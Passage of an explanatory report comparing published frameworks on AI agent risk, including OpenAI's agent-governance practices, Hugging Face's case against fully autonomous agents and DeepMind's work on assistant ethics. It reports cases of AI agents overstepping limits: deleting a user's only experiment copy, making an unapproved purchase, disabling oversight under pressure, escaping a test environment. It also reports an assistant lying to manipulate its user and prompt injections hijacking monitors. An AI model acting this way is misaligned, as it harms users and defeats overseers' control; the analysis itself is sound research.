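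Records of individual steps are more informative. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. Agents still completed the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. But errors were far from independent, since the step after a wrong one was roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. The figures in the table are therefore a rough guide to why long tasks are hard, and should not be used to forecast a particular agent's performance. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent error "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

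Rahman and colleagues also found that one agent, after running out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room and then completed its task. A deployer who tested only whether agents finished their tasks would have counted this run as a success.

### Limits, approval and cautious defaults

Shavit and colleagues also say deployers should require the user's approval for high-stakes actions, such as large, irreversible payments. They suggest banning some actions outright, possibly including the control of weapons, and making agents stop periodically until a person reauthorises them. They concede that hurried users may become a "rubber stamp", and that users need enough information to judge what they are approving.

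Elish uses the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident to show what happens when people supervise a machine without the right information. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in one of the tanks, so operators inferred the level from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they misjudged the level, and much of the press then blamed human error. A user who approves an agent's action from a one-line summary is in a similar position.

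Shavit and colleagues also concede that a capable agent may get around a fixed restriction. An agent that cannot buy anything might email someone who can and persuade them to make the purchase. Shavit told the forum in April 2024 that, as far as he knew, no OpenAI system could start a transaction without a review. Less than a year later, OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without his approval.

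*The Perils of Agency* (2026) provides some evidence of how widely developers use such limits. Of the 35 developers of agent products in the paper, 14 described checking whether agents had completed tasks correctly, nine controlled which data and tools agents could reach, and three used timeouts. Some of the others may have used these methods without mentioning them, but these numbers are not evidence of an agreed baseline.

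The third practice, cautious default behaviour, is mainly the developer's responsibility. An agent should assume, for example, that users don't want it to spend their money. It should choose the least disruptive way to reach a goal and ask when it is unsure what the user wants. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that too many questions make an agent tiresome and may require users to disclose private information. Even an agent that correctly identifies what users want may not pursue it. Some models, for instance, tell users what they seem to want to hear.

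### Watching, tracing and stopping agents

Under the fourth practice, deployers show users the agent's written reasoning and a record of its actions so that users can spot mistakes. However, the written reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer, and it can run to thousands of words for a single action. An agent that has to justify an action afterwards is also likely to invent an explanation.

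The fifth practice, automatic monitoring, is meant for agents that produce more activity than people can review. A second AI system reads the agent's reasoning and actions and checks whether they fit the user's goals. This can double the cost of running an agent, or more, so competing deployers may be tempted to skimp on it. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent may also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text. The records that monitoring requires also create privacy risks, and governments could use them as a means of control.

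Rahman and colleagues later tested this idea by asking six leading models to find the first mistake in an agent's run. The best of them found it in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for this task did better. Monitoring is therefore feasible, but a deployer cannot assume that a powerful general model will be good at it.

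The sixth practice is to make agents traceable. Each running agent could carry an identifier linked to its user, and a bank could demand that identifier before accepting a payment. Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many settings to limit surveillance. They expect criminals to try to forge identifiers, and note that a hacker's victim may never get the chance to ask for one.

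The last practice is to make sure that the user can always turn off an agent and any other agents it has started. Stopping an agent partway through a task can do harm. If an agent is arranging a meeting of five people and has invited two when the user stops it, something must tell those two that the meeting may not happen. Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents prepare such a fallback before they act, but admit that for complicated tasks the fallback might need to be another agent. If the user cannot or will not stop a harmful agent, the deployer or the compute provider could do so, but they would need to know roughly what their machines were running, which again raises privacy concerns. In the talk, Shavit described shutdown as an engineering problem and found it "weird that nobody's doing it".

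### Effects beyond a single agent

The white paper has a separate section on indirect impacts, which arise from the use of many agents and from society's reaction to them. The first is a race to adopt agents. For example, if coding agents write software quickly but sometimes leave serious security flaws, a company that believes its rivals are using them without supervision may feel it has to do the same. All the companies then become vulnerable, even if each would have preferred to go more slowly.

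Agents could also put people out of work, or make their jobs less secure by making their skills less rare. Shavit and colleagues think agents might raise productivity and help small firms, but spreading the benefits widely will take deliberate policy. In computer security, defenders can rely on human monitoring partly because a limited number of human attackers can launch only so many attacks. If agents automate attack more easily than defence, the balance between the two will shift towards attackers, though it could also shift towards defenders.

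The fourth impact is correlated failure, in which many agents built from similar models or data fail together. Suppose a lender's chatbots handle 10,000 applications a day and fail on 1% of them. Staff can process those 100 by hand, but if one fault disables every chatbot, they face all 10,000. Managers may find it hard to justify paying for spare staff to prepare for an event that has never happened, and over time people may lose the skills to take over from the chatbots.

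These are systemic harms like those Chan and colleagues had described ten months earlier. Shavit and colleagues suggest a few remedies, such as wider monitoring and stronger fallback arrangements, but say that fully addressing the harms will require strategies "beyond this paper's proposals".

### Testing the charge of underplaying

The charge fails on diffused responsibility. Shavit and colleagues explain the problem clearly with the cheesecake example, and their whole system of practices is an attempt to solve it. They cite Elish for the danger that a party may take the blame for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

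The white paper also gives loss of control more than a passing mention. It describes two ways in which people might become unable to shut agents down. Society might depend on agents so heavily that stopping them would be ruinous, as it would be with the electricity grid, or an agent might copy its own code to computers beyond its operator's reach. The proposed remedy is to settle beforehand who will be accountable even after control is lost, so that companies invest in prevention. This is weak protection against the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. On the scale for judging documents, the white paper stops short of the last step. It attaches practices to both risks and often says who should act, but it gives no results showing how well OpenAI's own systems met the practices.

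The white paper differs from outside accounts in what it assumes and in what it leaves to others. Shavit and colleagues generally assume that humans set an agent's goals. They mention that an agent might resist shutdown because staying on would help it reach a goal, but they treat agents with aims of their own as a minor topic. Chan and colleagues had given such behaviour more attention.

The paper also defines "user-alignment" as a system's tendency to follow the user's goals. By that definition, an agent that competently carries out a user's extortion scheme is well aligned. Shavit and colleagues address such cases separately, suggesting that agents refuse some harmful requests. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the paper's contributors, later went much further. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that break the law when it serves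 the person they work for, and argue that agents should be built to refuse illegal orders, especially in government.

Users and companies can have conflicting interests too. A user who asks for cheap eggs wants the cheapest shop, while the company behind the agent may earn more by sending orders to a partner. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* points out that standard alignment practice does not address this conflict, and proposes adding a duty of loyalty to the user.

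The white paper explicitly excludes two subjects from its practices: how to train a model to be capable and aligned, and how to protect an agent from hijacking. Both depend heavily on the developer. With these excluded, the developer takes the lead in only one of the seven practices, setting default behaviour, and most of the others fall mainly to deployers and users. OpenAI was often a deployer too, so it was not exempting itself from those practices. But a small company that builds on OpenAI's model has to test a system whose training it cannot inspect.

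Cobbe, Veale and Singh had identified this difficulty earlier in 2023 in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*. They describe an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see what others in its supply chain are doing. Customers know little about how a model was made, and its provider knows little about how they use it, so often nobody can assess the whole risk. Shavit and colleagues cite this work on the risk of misplaced blame and the variety of roles in the industry.

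Shavit and colleagues do not take up the argument about power made by Cobbe and colleagues, who say that large providers arrange their supply chains to keep control while minimising their own accountability. Providers set the terms of use, can change or withdraw a service at will, and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. In this account, responsibility spreads partly because powerful companies benefit from spreading it, whereas in the white paper it looks more like a coordination failure that shared standards could fix. Shavit and colleagues mention that large firms can afford to run more agents, but they do not treat the developer's own power as a main risk. They cite Chan and colleagues for the term "agentic AI systems" and for the need to make agents safe (and once, apparently by mistake, for self-driving cars), but not for their warning about the "coding elite".

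The white paper also does not directly address whether companies should refrain from building some agents. It focuses on which practices would prevent failures and abuses, and who should adopt them. It proposes that some users decline to delegate a task and that some deployers block certain actions. It also raises the question of whether all agents should have to reason in ordinary language, which would rule out some designs. These ideas fall short of the limit on agency that Chan and colleagues had proposed for certain sectors.

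### Whether an initial outline is a sufficient defence

Shavit and colleagues anticipated many of these criticisms. They called the practices "an initial outline" and said they were insufficient even for the AI systems of 2023, "let alone" for catastrophic risks from advanced ones. They named hijacking as a significant challenge that would need new practices. They left out training methods because the field was changing too quickly for anyone to settle on best practice.

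OpenAI was also addressing the gravest risks in other work. On 18 December 2023, it published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which set out how it would track and guard against catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). At the time, it also had a separate team working on aligning systems much smarter than people. It had promised that work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023.

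This is a good defence against the charge of concealment, since anyone who read the white paper would know it was incomplete. It is a less convincing explanation of the omissions. Methods for monitoring agents and reading their reasoning were immature too, yet Shavit and colleagues included them and listed the open questions. They could have done the same for hijacking. They could also have discussed the developer's power without further technical progress, since their reference list included two papers on it and OpenAI could have examined its own terms of service.

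Shavit and colleagues expected society to agree on new practices repeatedly as AI systems became more capable. Their 2023 paper can therefore be defended as a first outline, but that defence becomes weaker with each later guide that leaves the same gaps.

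## February 2025: Hugging Face researchers argue against fully autonomous agents

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, published fourteen months after OpenAI's white paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) consider whether companies should build some agents at all, a question the white paper had largely set aside. They define a fully autonomous agent as a system that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They think agents over which people keep some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and do not object to agents in general.

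The four authors, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh, Sasha Luccioni and Giada Pistilli, worked at Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models, datasets and software. The company benefits when people build with open tools, and it publishes smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. But it does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic to sell a leading agent, so a ban on the most autonomous agents would hurt its business less than theirs. Mitchell, its chief ethics scientist, founded and once co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI*.

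### Five levels of control

Mitchell and colleagues sort systems by how much the model, rather than code people wrote beforehand, determines what a program does next. They adapted their scale from one Hugging Face published with smolagents. The last column below adds a hypothetical example, software that handles a shop's email.

| Level | What the model does | Who controls what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
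| Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's course | People control everything | Displays a summary of each email |
| Router | Chooses between paths | People decide how each function works, and the system decides when to use it | Sends each email to refunds or to deliveries |
| Tool call | Determines how functions run | People decide what the system does, and the system decides how | Fills in the amount and issues a refund |
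| Multi-step agent | Decides what to do next and when to stop | People decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how | Looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays and replies |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and runs new code | The system controls everything | Writes and runs a program to collect data from the courier's website, which nobody had planned for |

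Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (January 2025), by the same researchers, used an earlier version of the scale. It put "the developer" in control at the lower levels, and at the top level the developer still defined the system's high-level functions. In February the researchers changed "developer" to "human" and listed only the system as in control at the top level. The new wording is vaguer about who should keep control, since the human could be a developer, a deployer or a user. They also softened their January claim that agents able to write and run unconstrained code would have the ability to override all human control, writing in February that such freedom creates the potential to do so.

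The paper also defines AI agents in general, as software that can make plans suited to its context in environments where outcomes are uncertain. All Tech Is Human's *This Month in Responsible AI with Margaret Mitchell*, a summary of an interview about the paper, presents this as the definition of a fully autonomous agent. Under that definition, the proposed ban would cover OpenAI's Operator and almost every other agent on sale, but Mitchell and colleagues meant it to cover only the last row of the table.

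### Fourteen values and three patterns

Mitchell and colleagues began with what people were saying about agents. They collected statements about what agents are, what they can do, and what good or harm they might bring, drawing on product pages, industry surveys, company case studies, news articles and research. They picked out recurring claims, such as that agents save time, and settled on 14 values: accuracy, assistiveness, consistency, efficiency, equity, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, relevance, safety, security, sustainability, trust and truthfulness. Then they considered what happens to each value as autonomy increases, and found three patterns:

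- Inherent risk comes from the underlying model and is present at every level. A language model that invents facts can do so in a simple summary or in the middle of a long task.
- Amplified risk grows with autonomy. An invented fact in a summary misleads its reader, but a multi-step agent may choose the wrong tool because of it and then build further steps on the result.
- In a countervailing relationship, autonomy increases both benefit and risk. An agent that needs less guidance can take more work off an employee's hands, and can also replace the employee.

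In the paper's main text, autonomy amplifies the risk for nine of the 14 values. The effect is mixed for the other five: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability. Seven of the 14 also carry an inherent risk.

These classifications are judgements, and the paper is not always consistent about them. In the main text, Mitchell and colleagues mark humanlikeness as a risk that grows with autonomy, but they also write that even the simplest system can seem uncannily human, and in the appendix they put humanlikeness in the mixed group. They do not report how many documents they read, and they did not count harms at each level. They offer the list as a starting point for ethical deliberation. Their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy therefore rests on reasoning about how harm could happen, and confirming it would require data on deployed agents.

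### Safety, security, privacy and trust up the levels

Safety is the paper's main concern because a safety failure can cause other failures. A simple processor or a router can do only what its developers have laid out. Once a model chooses how to use tools, actions that are harmless separately may combine into something harmful. For example, an agent that can read a calendar and post on social media could publicly reveal that a family is away from home. According to the appendix, such risks become "impossible to predict or prevent" with multi-step agents, and the potential for harm is unlimited at the highest level of autonomy.

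Agents that use the same screens as people can do the same things, and may do them without triggering a warning. Mitchell and colleagues mention deleting files, impersonating users and spending money with a stored credit card, and say technology companies had held back from releasing agents that could buy things autonomously. Around the same time, Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him first, as it was supposed to do.

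Security changes most sharply at the fifth and last level, where an agent writes new code and may open a breach that developers did not foresee. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders.

The threat to privacy grows more steadily. A personal agent is more useful if it knows where its user is going and who they are meeting, and each new source of data reveals more when combined with the others. The appendix describes a progression from strictly limited access, through unexpected combinations of data and detailed user profiles, to unrestricted sharing. Some of the people exposed may never have consented, such as the other person on a phone call that the agent can hear.

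Trust makes the other problems worse. People can check everything a simple processor does and can audit a router's choices, but according to the appendix, validation is impossible once an agent chains many steps. People are also more likely to believe a system's errors when it is usually right. Mitchell and colleagues describe how harms can then "snowball". For example, an attacker could hijack a trusted agent, extract confidential information, and use it to damage the user's reputation or finances and to find more victims.

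If the appendix is right that nobody can predict, prevent or validate what multi-step agents do, it is hard to see why Mitchell and colleagues would accept those agents and rule out only fully autonomous ones. Either the appendix overstates the danger of multi-step agents or the ban should cover them too. The best reason for drawing the line where they did is security, because a developer loses a specific power at the fully autonomous level.

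### Whether rising risk justifies a ban

The paper's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people give up.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risk to them, especially to their safety.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code may be able to override the limits people have set.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and agents under some human control offer a better balance.
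5. Therefore, nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The first premise is close to a definition, and the second summarises the analysis of the 14 values. Together they justify caution but not a ban, because benefits may rise too. Suppose moving an agent up one level raises its expected benefit from 60 to 80 and its expected harm from 20 to 30, on some common measure. The risk rises by half, but the net benefit also rises, from 40 to 50.

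The fourth premise is meant to close this gap, but it is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists several benefits at the top level, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on environmental problems. "No clear benefit" must therefore mean that the benefits do not outweigh the harms. The appendix grades each value at each level by whether benefits exceed risks, but Mitchell and colleagues don't explain how they weighed the two.

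The third premise supports the conclusion better. When a multi-step agent makes a mistake, the people running it can withdraw a tool or stop the task. If an agent can write code to get around any restriction, they may be unable to correct that mistake or any later one. The harm then has no obvious limit, so a comparison like the one above no longer works, and even a small chance of such a loss of control might outweigh large everyday benefits. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this argument when they insist that people must keep the ability to say "no". The argument assumes that giving an agent the ability to write code creates a real chance of it escaping control, but not that risk rises smoothly with autonomy.

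### Whether code is the right place for the line

There is good reason to single out agents that write code, because they can create functions their developers did not supply. The developer of a multi-step agent supplies a fixed set of functions and can inspect or remove each one. If the agent has five functions and takes ten steps, there are 5<sup>10</sup>, or nearly ten million, possible sequences. Nobody can check them all, but each uses only those five functions.

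However, coding agents, which write and run code, are becoming part of everyday software development, according to AI Engineer's (2026) summary of a conference talk by Ben Burtenshaw. He describes a progression from a person and an agent writing specialised code together to an agent fine-tuning a language model from a single prompt.

An agent can write and run new code inside a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of a computer. For example, it might write a program to add up a shop's sales and run it on a copy of the figures with no internet connection. This agent matches the top row of the scale, yet it is far less dangerous than a multi-step agent that cannot write code but has unlimited access to the shop's bank account. Mitchell and colleagues themselves warn that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it.

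The words "beyond predefined constraints" would presumably exempt the agent in the sandbox. They appear in the paper's definition of full autonomy but not in its table, and the scope of the ban depends on what they mean. There are at least three possible readings:

- The agent has no limits at all. Hardly anyone would build such an agent deliberately, so a ban would change little.
- The agent's surroundings may have limits, but its code does not. The January essay suggests this reading, since it refers to code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer". A ban would then cover many ordinary coding agents, including those in sandboxes.
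- The developer has set limits, but the agent can get past them. This fits the fear of losing control best, but a developer might learn that an agent was fully autonomous only when the limits failed.

On the last reading, a fully autonomous agent can by definition escape its limits, and the paper's advice amounts to "do not run an agent that you cannot contain". That rule is sensible, but whether an agent satisfies it depends on how well its containment holds. Developers have to test this, because the agent's level on the scale does not show it. Such tests are needed in practice. The agents that broke into Hugging Face itself in July 2026 had been confined to a testing environment, according to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*.

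### How smolagents stands to the line

Much depends on the definition of a fully autonomous agent, because the top row of Mitchell and colleagues' scale, read literally, covers the kind of agent that Hugging Face's own library is designed to build. The library's launch announcement, reproduced in part in the software-engineering blog post *Agents, agents, better agents…*, introduced "simple agents that write actions in code". Such an agent writes a short program that calls the functions it needs, and the library runs the program. The announcement's own scale went up to three stars, the rating it gave to a model that controls its own iteration. Mitchell and colleagues added a fourth star for creating and running new code.

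Whether such an agent goes beyond predefined constraints depends on who runs it and how. Joshua Berkowitz's *Smolagents* describes secure execution as an option in the library. Deployers who use that option keep the agent's code within limits, but the code might exceed them if it runs directly on a computer that holds passwords and customer files.

Mitchell and colleagues knew the smolagents library well, and they thank Aymeric Roucher, the first author of its launch announcement, for significant contributions to their paper. Publishing smolagents is compatible with their position if people use it with suitable limits. But they do not discuss what a company owes the public when it releases a free tool that anyone could use to build the kind of agents its own researchers think nobody should build.

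### The nuclear false alarm

In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the mistake. The paper dates the alarm to 1980, but the news article it cites has 1979 in its title. NORAD, the North American air defence command, had serious false alarms in both years, so the paper and the article may refer to different events.

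The lesson is the same in either case, but it does not support a ban on agents that write code. The warning computers raised an alarm and left the response to people, so they would sit near the bottom of the five-level scale. They were dangerous because of the decision that depended on them. Software that only chooses which emergency call gets the next ambulance is a router, yet one wrong choice could kill someone. The scale measures how much a model decides but ignores the stakes, whereas Chan and colleagues had at least asked how directly a system affects the world.

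The example is better evidence for an independent check before any irreversible action, however simple the system, because the people who caught the mistake had other warning systems to consult.

### More about control than responsibility

Mitchell and colleagues do not include diffused responsibility among their 14 values, although readers sometimes treat the paper as a warning about it. They raise accountability and moral responsibility only briefly, when they discuss autonomous weapons. This may be partly because they built their list from claims about what agents offer, and companies advertise speed and convenience more often than clarity about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

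Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on ceded control and safety. They recommend that the industry adopt common levels of autonomy, that people have reliable ways to override agents, and that researchers develop methods of verifying that agents stay within their limits. They do not divide these tasks among developers, deployers and regulators. On the scale for judging documents, they recommend practices for loss of control but only mention diffused responsibility. OpenAI's white paper, written by the company's staff and contributors, had gone considerably further on responsibility. These two documents do not support the charge that developers neglected a risk that outsiders stressed, except on the question of which agents companies should refuse to build.

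In March 2025, the same researchers published an article for a wider public with a similar emphasis, *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*. They ask how much control people are willing to give up, and argue that agents should remain tools rather than decision-makers.

### Objections and replies

Mitchell and colleagues respond to two views opposed to their own. The first treats all agents alike, which they blame for much of the confusion about what agents can do. The second favors full autonomy. Some supporters think fully autonomous systems could help people understand human intelligence or make up for human error and irrationality. Others hold that artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would be fully autonomous by nature, and hope it would help end hunger and limit climate change.

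Mitchell and colleagues reply that if anyone develops artificial general intelligence, people should always keep some control over it. This restates their position without showing that a system under partial control could deliver the same benefits as a fully autonomous one. They also give little attention to the "rubber stamp" problem that OpenAI's white paper had conceded. Commercial demand is another obstacle. The One Useful Thing newsletter article *Agency and Agents* describes AI companies as wanting agents that can work for long periods without human intervention, so those companies evidently see a benefit in autonomy that Mitchell and colleagues do not.

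*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), an essay that cites the paper, instead treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step, or let a poor one run unattended. The essay's five levels describe the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who only watches. The same coding agent could therefore be at a low level in a company where staff approve each command and at a high level in another.

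This separates what an agent can do from how closely people supervise it, which avoids the problem with using code as the dividing line. The essay also proposes that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates" to developers, so that other companies would know how an agent behaves before connecting it to their own. Defining a user's role doesn't guarantee that the user will perform it, but the essay suggests testing agents together with users, which could show how closely people actually supervise them.

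Readers also responded in the comments under *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* on Hugging Face's website. The two longest critiques were chatbot output that readers had pasted in. In one, the chatbot objected that the definition of full autonomy is vague because all software runs within some constraints. Both critiques included a complaint about the lack of evidence from real deployments. Someone replied that posting a plausible but wrong chatbot review in public proved the paper's point about misplaced trust. That was a fair reply to the reader, but the objection about the definition is valid even though it came from a chatbot. Another commenter asked who remains accountable when an AI system fails, which the paper leaves open.

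### "AI Must not be Fully Autonomous"

In July 2025, six researchers at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden made a very similar argument in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025). The paper cites Mitchell and colleagues for the view that risk rises with autonomy. Both groups accept some autonomy and want people to keep oversight, but they mean different things by "fully autonomous".

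Adewumi and colleagues use a three-level scale from 1990. At the first level, a system achieves objectives that people have set; at the second, it also adapts to changes in its surroundings; and at the third, it develops its own objectives. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the third level and has no "responsible human oversight".

The two definitions can give opposite results. Adewumi and colleagues would call a trading agent fully autonomous if it started to pursue its own aim unsupervised, even if it had only a "buy" and a "sell" function. On the Hugging Face scale, it would be a multi-step agent. An agent that writes code without any restriction, but only to do what its user asked, is fully autonomous on the Hugging Face scale but not under Adewumi and colleagues' definition. Mitchell and colleagues worry mainly about what an agent can do, whereas Adewumi and colleagues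 worry more about what it is trying to achieve, and so about misalignment.

The paper gives 12 arguments against full autonomy. The first is that an AI system could replace the goal people gave it with one that threatens humanity's existence. Seven more concern misaligned or otherwise unacceptable behaviour, including bias, reward hacking and written reasoning that hides how a model reached its answer. The last four concern security weaknesses, job losses, blind trust in AI and a rise in AI incidents.

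Their evidence is more concrete than the Hugging Face paper's. They cite 2024 experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight after researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The experiments show that models could act against their overseers under pressure, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

The incident figures are weaker evidence. Adewumi and colleagues use a count of AI incidents reported in reputable international media, compiled by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The count stayed below 100 for about seven years, then rose sharply from February 2023 to more than 600. The rise began a few months after ChatGPT launched, when far more people were using AI and far more journalists were writing about it. The figures do not show how many incidents occurred per use, or whether systems with more autonomy caused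 more of them.

Adewumi and colleagues also argue that autonomous weapons at the second level, which adapt but don't set their own objectives, could be enough to threaten humanity if nobody oversaw them. If so, the lack of oversight matters more than whether the weapons have reached the third level, which counts against relying on levels at all. The nuclear false alarm similarly involved a simple system that was dangerous because of what it might set off.

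Adewumi and colleagues answer six counterarguments, including that companies already have safety measures. OpenAI, for example, had more than 100 outside experts look for weaknesses in GPT-4o before release, and Anthropic trains its models on a set of written principles. The researchers call such efforts "laudable" but reply that they do not guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight doesn't guarantee safety either. It would be more useful to compare how much risk each measure removes, and whether oversight catches the failures that training and testing miss.

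The researchers answer the claim that human involvement slows progress by arguing that removing people would leave those people without a meaningful contribution to make. They would keep people involved even where full automation was possible and profitable, partly to give workers time to learn new skills. This reason for slowing automation does not depend on whether agents are safe, so a company could not address it by building a more reliable agent.

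Adewumi and colleagues think the right form of oversight varies from use to use, so they do not prescribe a single one. They ask developers and other stakeholders to work out the details case by case, which leaves much of the task to the companies that build the agents.

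## 2024 and 2025: developers' guidance turns to security and user approval

One of the broadest accounts of the risks of AI agents came mainly from researchers at a company that builds them, rather than from outside critics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) covers manipulation, misplaced trust, unequal access, job losses, environmental costs and loss of control in more than 200 pages. Most of its 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or elsewhere in Google. Five did not, including Shannon Vallor, a professor of AI and data ethics at the University of Edinburgh, who discussed the paper with Iason Gabriel in Tech Policy Press' *Considering the Ethics of AI Assistants*.

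In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published practical guidance on agents. It focuses on hijacking and leaked data, and on getting the user's approval before an agent does something serious.

### Alignment among four parties

Gabriel and colleagues define an advanced AI assistant as an agent that people talk to in ordinary language and that plans and carries out actions for them in line with their expectations. OpenAI's 2023 white paper had defined alignment with the user only, whereas Gabriel and colleagues consider four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, including people who do not use assistants. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or harms the user or society without benefiting anyone.

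They list eight ways this can happen. The table applies them to an assistant that books travel. The example of hotels that pay to be preferred is adapted from the paper, and the others are hypothetical.

| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant, in pursuing its own goal | User | It talks a hesitant user into a trip because its training rewarded completed bookings |
| The assistant, in pursuing its own goal | Society | It spreads false travel warnings to steer people towards trips that are easier to book |
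| User | Society | It reserves seats on five trains and cancels four at the last minute |
| Developer | User | It favours hotels that have paid for access to the user |
| Developer | Society | The developer releases it early and leaves other people to bear the risk |
| Society | User | It refuses to book any flights, to cut emissions |
| Nobody | User | It books the wrong month |
| Nobody | Society | A shared fault makes thousands of assistants reserve rooms that stay empty |

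Gabriel and colleagues deliberately leave some combinations out of their definition of misalignment. If strong privacy protection pleases users but deprives the developer of valuable data, the product may fail commercially, but they would not call it misaligned for that reason. Their definition counts an agent that helps its user commit extortion as misaligned, while the white paper's does not.

The scheme also covers harm from a product that works as its developer intended. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) reports that Gabriel and Keeling later observed that standard accounts of alignment had tended to leave out developers who gain at users' expense. It proposes judging developers by the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour that the law places on people in positions of trust.

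Much depends on what counts as "disproportionately" favouring the developer. A travel assistant that earns its developer a small commission favours the developer a little, and nobody would object to every such arrangement. Gabriel and colleagues want society to set the standard through a fair public process, but they concede that developers often choose a model's principles privately, drawing on company policies, legal texts and human rights documents. Until a public process exists, each developer decides whether it is favouring itself too much.

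### Manipulation and misplaced trust

Gabriel and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which bypasses a person's ability to weigh reasons, from deception, coercion and exploitation. One of their examples is a fitness assistant that claims to work for its user's health but also tries to keep the user engaged with the app. Even if everything it tells the user is true, the user can't judge the advice properly without knowing about the second aim.

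An assistant might also manipulate people without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical case the paper takes from earlier research, an assistant learns during training that its user likes to hold meetings in restaurants. When a pandemic begins, the user no longer wants to, but the assistant keeps pursuing its old goal. It persuades the user to meet in a restaurant by lying about how well a vaccine works, and the user falls ill. Asking for the user's approval would not have helped, because the assistant had manipulated the user into giving it.

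The paper separates two kinds of trust. Competence trust is the belief that an assistant can do its job, and alignment trust is the belief that the assistant and its developer have the right motives towards the user. A travel assistant that is good at finding rooms could deserve competence trust but not alignment trust, because it favours hotels that pay its developer. Users can learn about competence from experience, but to judge alignment they need to know what the product optimises for and who pays the developer, and they usually lack that information. Gabriel and colleagues therefore ask developers, who do have it, to publish evidence that outsiders can check.

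### What happens when many people have assistants

Gabriel and colleagues think assistants that respond to one another could produce runaway processes like the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. American shares began to fall rapidly at 2.32 pm that day, lost a trillion dollars in value within fifteen minutes, and regained most of it over the next twenty. Many experts blame automated trading programs, whose sales set off further sales until an automatic pause in trading broke the cycle. Testing each assistant separately might not reveal the danger, since each could be behaving sensibly given what the others were doing.

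Assistants might also pressure other people by committing their users quickly and irrevocably. The paper compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out the window, so the other has to swerve. If Rita's assistant commits her to one restaurant before Robert has a say, he can accept it or eat alone. This matters little between friends, but it would matter more between elected representatives dividing public money between schools and social care.

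Like Chan and colleagues, the paper warns of losing control of an assistant with a badly chosen goal, which might gather resources or resist being switched off. It notes that scientists disagree about whether this could threaten humanity's existence. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that developers build ways to disable assistants quickly, and suggest that regulators may need the power to make a company withdraw one. They also want "circuit breakers" for society, modelled on those that pause share trading.

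Most of the recommendations name developers, policymakers or both, but many only describe what these parties "can" do. The paper is research and does not bind Google's product teams. Its lead authors later published a comment in *Nature* with James Evans of the University of Chicago, *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* (Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), on safety, human–machine relationships and social coordination.

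### Four guides and their readers

The 2025 documents had different readers:

- Microsoft's came out in April. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, list 27 ways for agents to fail. They worked in or with the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. Microsoft recommended the list to engineers, security specialists and staff who manage a company's risks.
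- OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, also from April, is for product and engineering teams building their first agents. It draws on the experience of OpenAI's customers.
- In May, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025), in *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, addressed companies that develop agent products, and described the defences Google itself uses.
- Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* followed in August. It sets out principles that Anthropic aims to follow in its own work and hopes will contribute to common standards.

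The Microsoft, OpenAI and Google documents assign most tasks to the team that builds an agent product, usually the deployer. Anthropic writes mainly about its own conduct but also refers customers to guidance on protecting their data.

### Hijacking and leaked data

Bryan and colleagues classify 16 of their 27 failures as security failures, in which the system loses confidentiality, availability or integrity. The other 11 are safety failures, which usually harm users or society. They consider prompt injection potentially the most serious failure, because agents constantly read outside material and an injection can lead to many of the other failures.

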